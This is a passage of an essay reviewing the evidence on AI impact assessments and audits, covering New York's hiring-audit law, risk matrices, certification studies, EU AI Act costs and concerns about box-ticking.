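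Auditors also differ in how they apply the law. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1. The law divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Auditors will presumably find it harder to agree on whether an interference with privacy is "serious" than on how to calculate a ratio.

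The template also matters. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students, in teams of three or four, assess an imaginary AI system during an 80-minute class. Half the teams assessed a general video chatbot, and the other half assessed one that interviews job candidates. Each team filled in one of three real templates, from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's council of chief information officers.

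Afterwards, five students who had used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their main concerns, and nobody else did. Several who had used the American template, the only one with a question about children, worried about children. The students were not experts and the groups were small, so this is only suggestive, but it makes sense that people would find the harms their template mentions. Two organisations could competently assess the same hiring tool and list different harms because they used different standards.

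No published experiment appears to have measured how far many professional assessors agree when they assess the same real AI system. Similar studies in other fields have found wide disagreement. In a European project that ended in 2002, seven expert teams assessed the same ammonia plant, and their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed by orders of magnitude. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, asked people to rate the hazards of leisure activities and found that ratings of the same hazard varied enormously, even after long reflection.

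A risk matrix is a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other, where each cell has a rating such as "medium" or "high". It is probably the most popular tool in risk assessment, and HUDERIA is one of the methods that let teams use it. It has a mathematical flaw on top of the disagreement between its users. Suppose an assessor of a hiring tool uses this grid, where severity is the income an applicant loses:

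| | Minor: under 1 month's pay | Moderate: 1 to 6 months' | Serious: over 6 months' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| Possible: 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely: under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Each applicant in one group has a 9% chance of losing 24 months' pay, an average loss of 2.2 months, and the risk grid rates this "medium". Each applicant in another group has a 55% chance of losing 1.2 months' pay, an average loss of 0.7 months, and the grid rates this "high". An employer that dealt with the "high" risk first would be addressing the smaller average loss per applicant.

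*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that risk matrices cannot, in general, avoid ranking errors, because their wide categories throw away information. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When more severe risks tend to be less likely, as is often the case, its rankings can be worse than random. It is therefore better to write down the estimated ranges and use the colours only in the summary, if at all.

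Most AI frameworks do little to prevent these problems. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 frameworks collected in November 2022, including IEEE 7010, the Canadian questionnaire and a draft of NIST's framework. It found that the frameworks relied mainly on assessors' subjective answers to questions. Only two covered the risks that protective measures leave or create, and both did so briefly.

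Their review is now mostly of historical interest, because it predates the final NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42005 and prEN 18228, which does cover residual risk. *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, compares what different laws require of an assessment, such as bias tests and plans to reduce risks. Both reviews compare what documents require, so neither could show which framework leads to safer systems, and no later review seems to have done so.

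Language models might make assessments more consistent, or at least cheaper. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that drafts a risk report for an AI model from about 450,000 existing model descriptions and 600 real incidents. Fifty developers preferred its reports to the usual ones, and in another study of 115 developers, designers and media workers, the reports encouraged more careful choices between models. But people can prefer a report that is wrong. Consistency could also be misleading, because ten employers who use the same model to assess risks may agree simply because it misses the same harms each time. An employer would be wise to use the model to lengthen its list of possible harms and have people who know the setting rate them.

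### Does anything change?

In the classroom study by Johnson and Heidari, half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to address. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and more of them suggested ways to reduce the harm. But every team completed an assessment, so there was no comparison group, and eighty minutes of conversation about AI without an assessment form might have had the same effect.

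Real cases are harder to interpret. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the audit law, but still used them elsewhere. This helped applicants only if the employer's recruiters are fairer than its software, and no one is required to audit the recruiters.

San José, California, ran a pilot of cameras whose footage helped companies train software to detect potholes, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. The city's privacy office had been working on an impact assessment process with the research institute Data & Society, which describes the case in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Community groups were meant to use the process to respond to the pilot and influence its scope, but the fierce public reaction came after a journalist reported on the pilot.

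Public testing by outsiders has the best record. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The error rates were much higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for that group.

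The comparison with Amazon and Kairos makes this evidence stronger than a before-and-after study, although five companies are very few. Unlike in the usual impact assessment, outsiders chose the test, named the companies and published the numbers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that researchers build nearly all such audits by hand and run them once. A vendor that retrains its model every month could undo the improvement before anyone tests it again.

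Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial comparing harm to the people affected by AI systems between organisations that assess their systems and organisations that don't. A government introducing an assessment duty in stages could run one fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which agencies start first, then comparing complaints and overturned decisions between the early and late groups.

### Evidence from factories

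Companies have had their management systems certified for decades, so more research exists on whether this kind of certification works. The main difficulty is selection bias. If certified factories have fewer accidents, that may be because well-run factories are more likely to apply.

To deal with this, researchers can match each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past performance, then compare how both change afterwards. They can also model the decision to get certified and check whether the result holds after accounting for it. Neither method removes the problem completely, because a new manager might both improve safety and apply for the certificate, and no database records how good a firm's managers are.

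*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian firms, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. The effect on workers' safety was much less clear. Adopters were slightly more likely to report no injuries, but there was no sign that their total injury costs fell. A management standard can therefore help a company without doing much for people its managers did not have in mind.

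The findings are better for standards that address the harm itself. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities covered by air pollution law. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers accounted for past performance and the decision to get certified. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard. Safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, which confirms the selection bias, but certification was also followed by about a fifth fewer injuries and illnesses.

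These results give some reason to think ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could help, even though auditors check the company's processes and not its products. But a factory manager usually hears about a broken arm the same day, while an employer may never learn that its software rejected a good candidate. US law also requires many firms to record injuries and emissions, which gave the researchers data to compare. Nobody keeps such records for unfair rejections by AI, so a similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 isn't possible yet.

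Who pays the auditor also matters, and in New York the employer pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. New York could copy this arrangement without changing what the auditors measure. The experiment deserves more attention from people who write AI rules, because it showed a big effect and is the only large experiment on auditor independence discussed here.

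### What assessments cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a provider about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, or roughly 4%. Checking conformity would add €3,000 to €7,500. A business that used the system might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The hiring vendor would therefore pay at most €14,500. If it sold the tool to ten employers with 10,000 applicants each, it would pay about 15 cents per applicant in the first year. A start-up with one customer and 500 applicants would pay €29 per applicant. The work of assessing a tool hardly depends on how many people use it, so the burden falls mainly on small firms.

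The quality management system costs much more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used such figures to warn in 2021 that a small company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that many companies already have a quality management system and that a company needs only one, however many products it sells. Both points are fair, but a new company with a single product would still have to set up a system and could not spread the cost over other products.

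All these figures are forecasts made before the law was final. The duties for hiring tools begin only in December 2027, so nobody has yet been able to measure what providers actually spend. There is also no good estimate of the benefits, because that would require knowing how much harm assessments prevent.

### Box-ticking and the use of records

Critics say that assessments mostly produce paperwork. Das and colleagues warn that documents like Canada's register could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise", in which people can see that a system exists but can't challenge it. The New York audit based on random numbers is an extreme example of box-ticking, and it may do more harm than no audit if it reassures applicants or regulators. Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the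 published version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

The usual reply is that even a poor record is evidence. Researchers discovered the random numbers only because the auditor had described the method in a public document. The state auditors found the 17 potential problems in documents that companies had posted themselves. Records can also help organisations improve. Early Canadian assessments often came from IT departments. Officials told Kaye that quality rose when legal and subject experts joined in, including at the immigration department, which accounts for nearly half of the published assessments. The officials were judging their own programme, but outsiders can check their claim by comparing the older assessments with the newer ones.

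Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries*, studied one form of enforcement, California's practice of choosing some workplaces for inspection at random. The 409 inspected workplaces then had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales. Random selection would suit AI audits too, because it doesn't depend on complaints.

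Records would also be more useful if they contained predictions that could turn out to be wrong. An entry such as "risk of bias: medium" is too vague to be proved wrong. If an employer writes "we expect the women's interview rate to be at least 0.9 times the men's in the first year" and the ratio turns out to be 0.77, it can ask what its assessor overlooked. A regulator that collected a few hundred such predictions with their outcomes could begin to learn which assessment methods predict harm.
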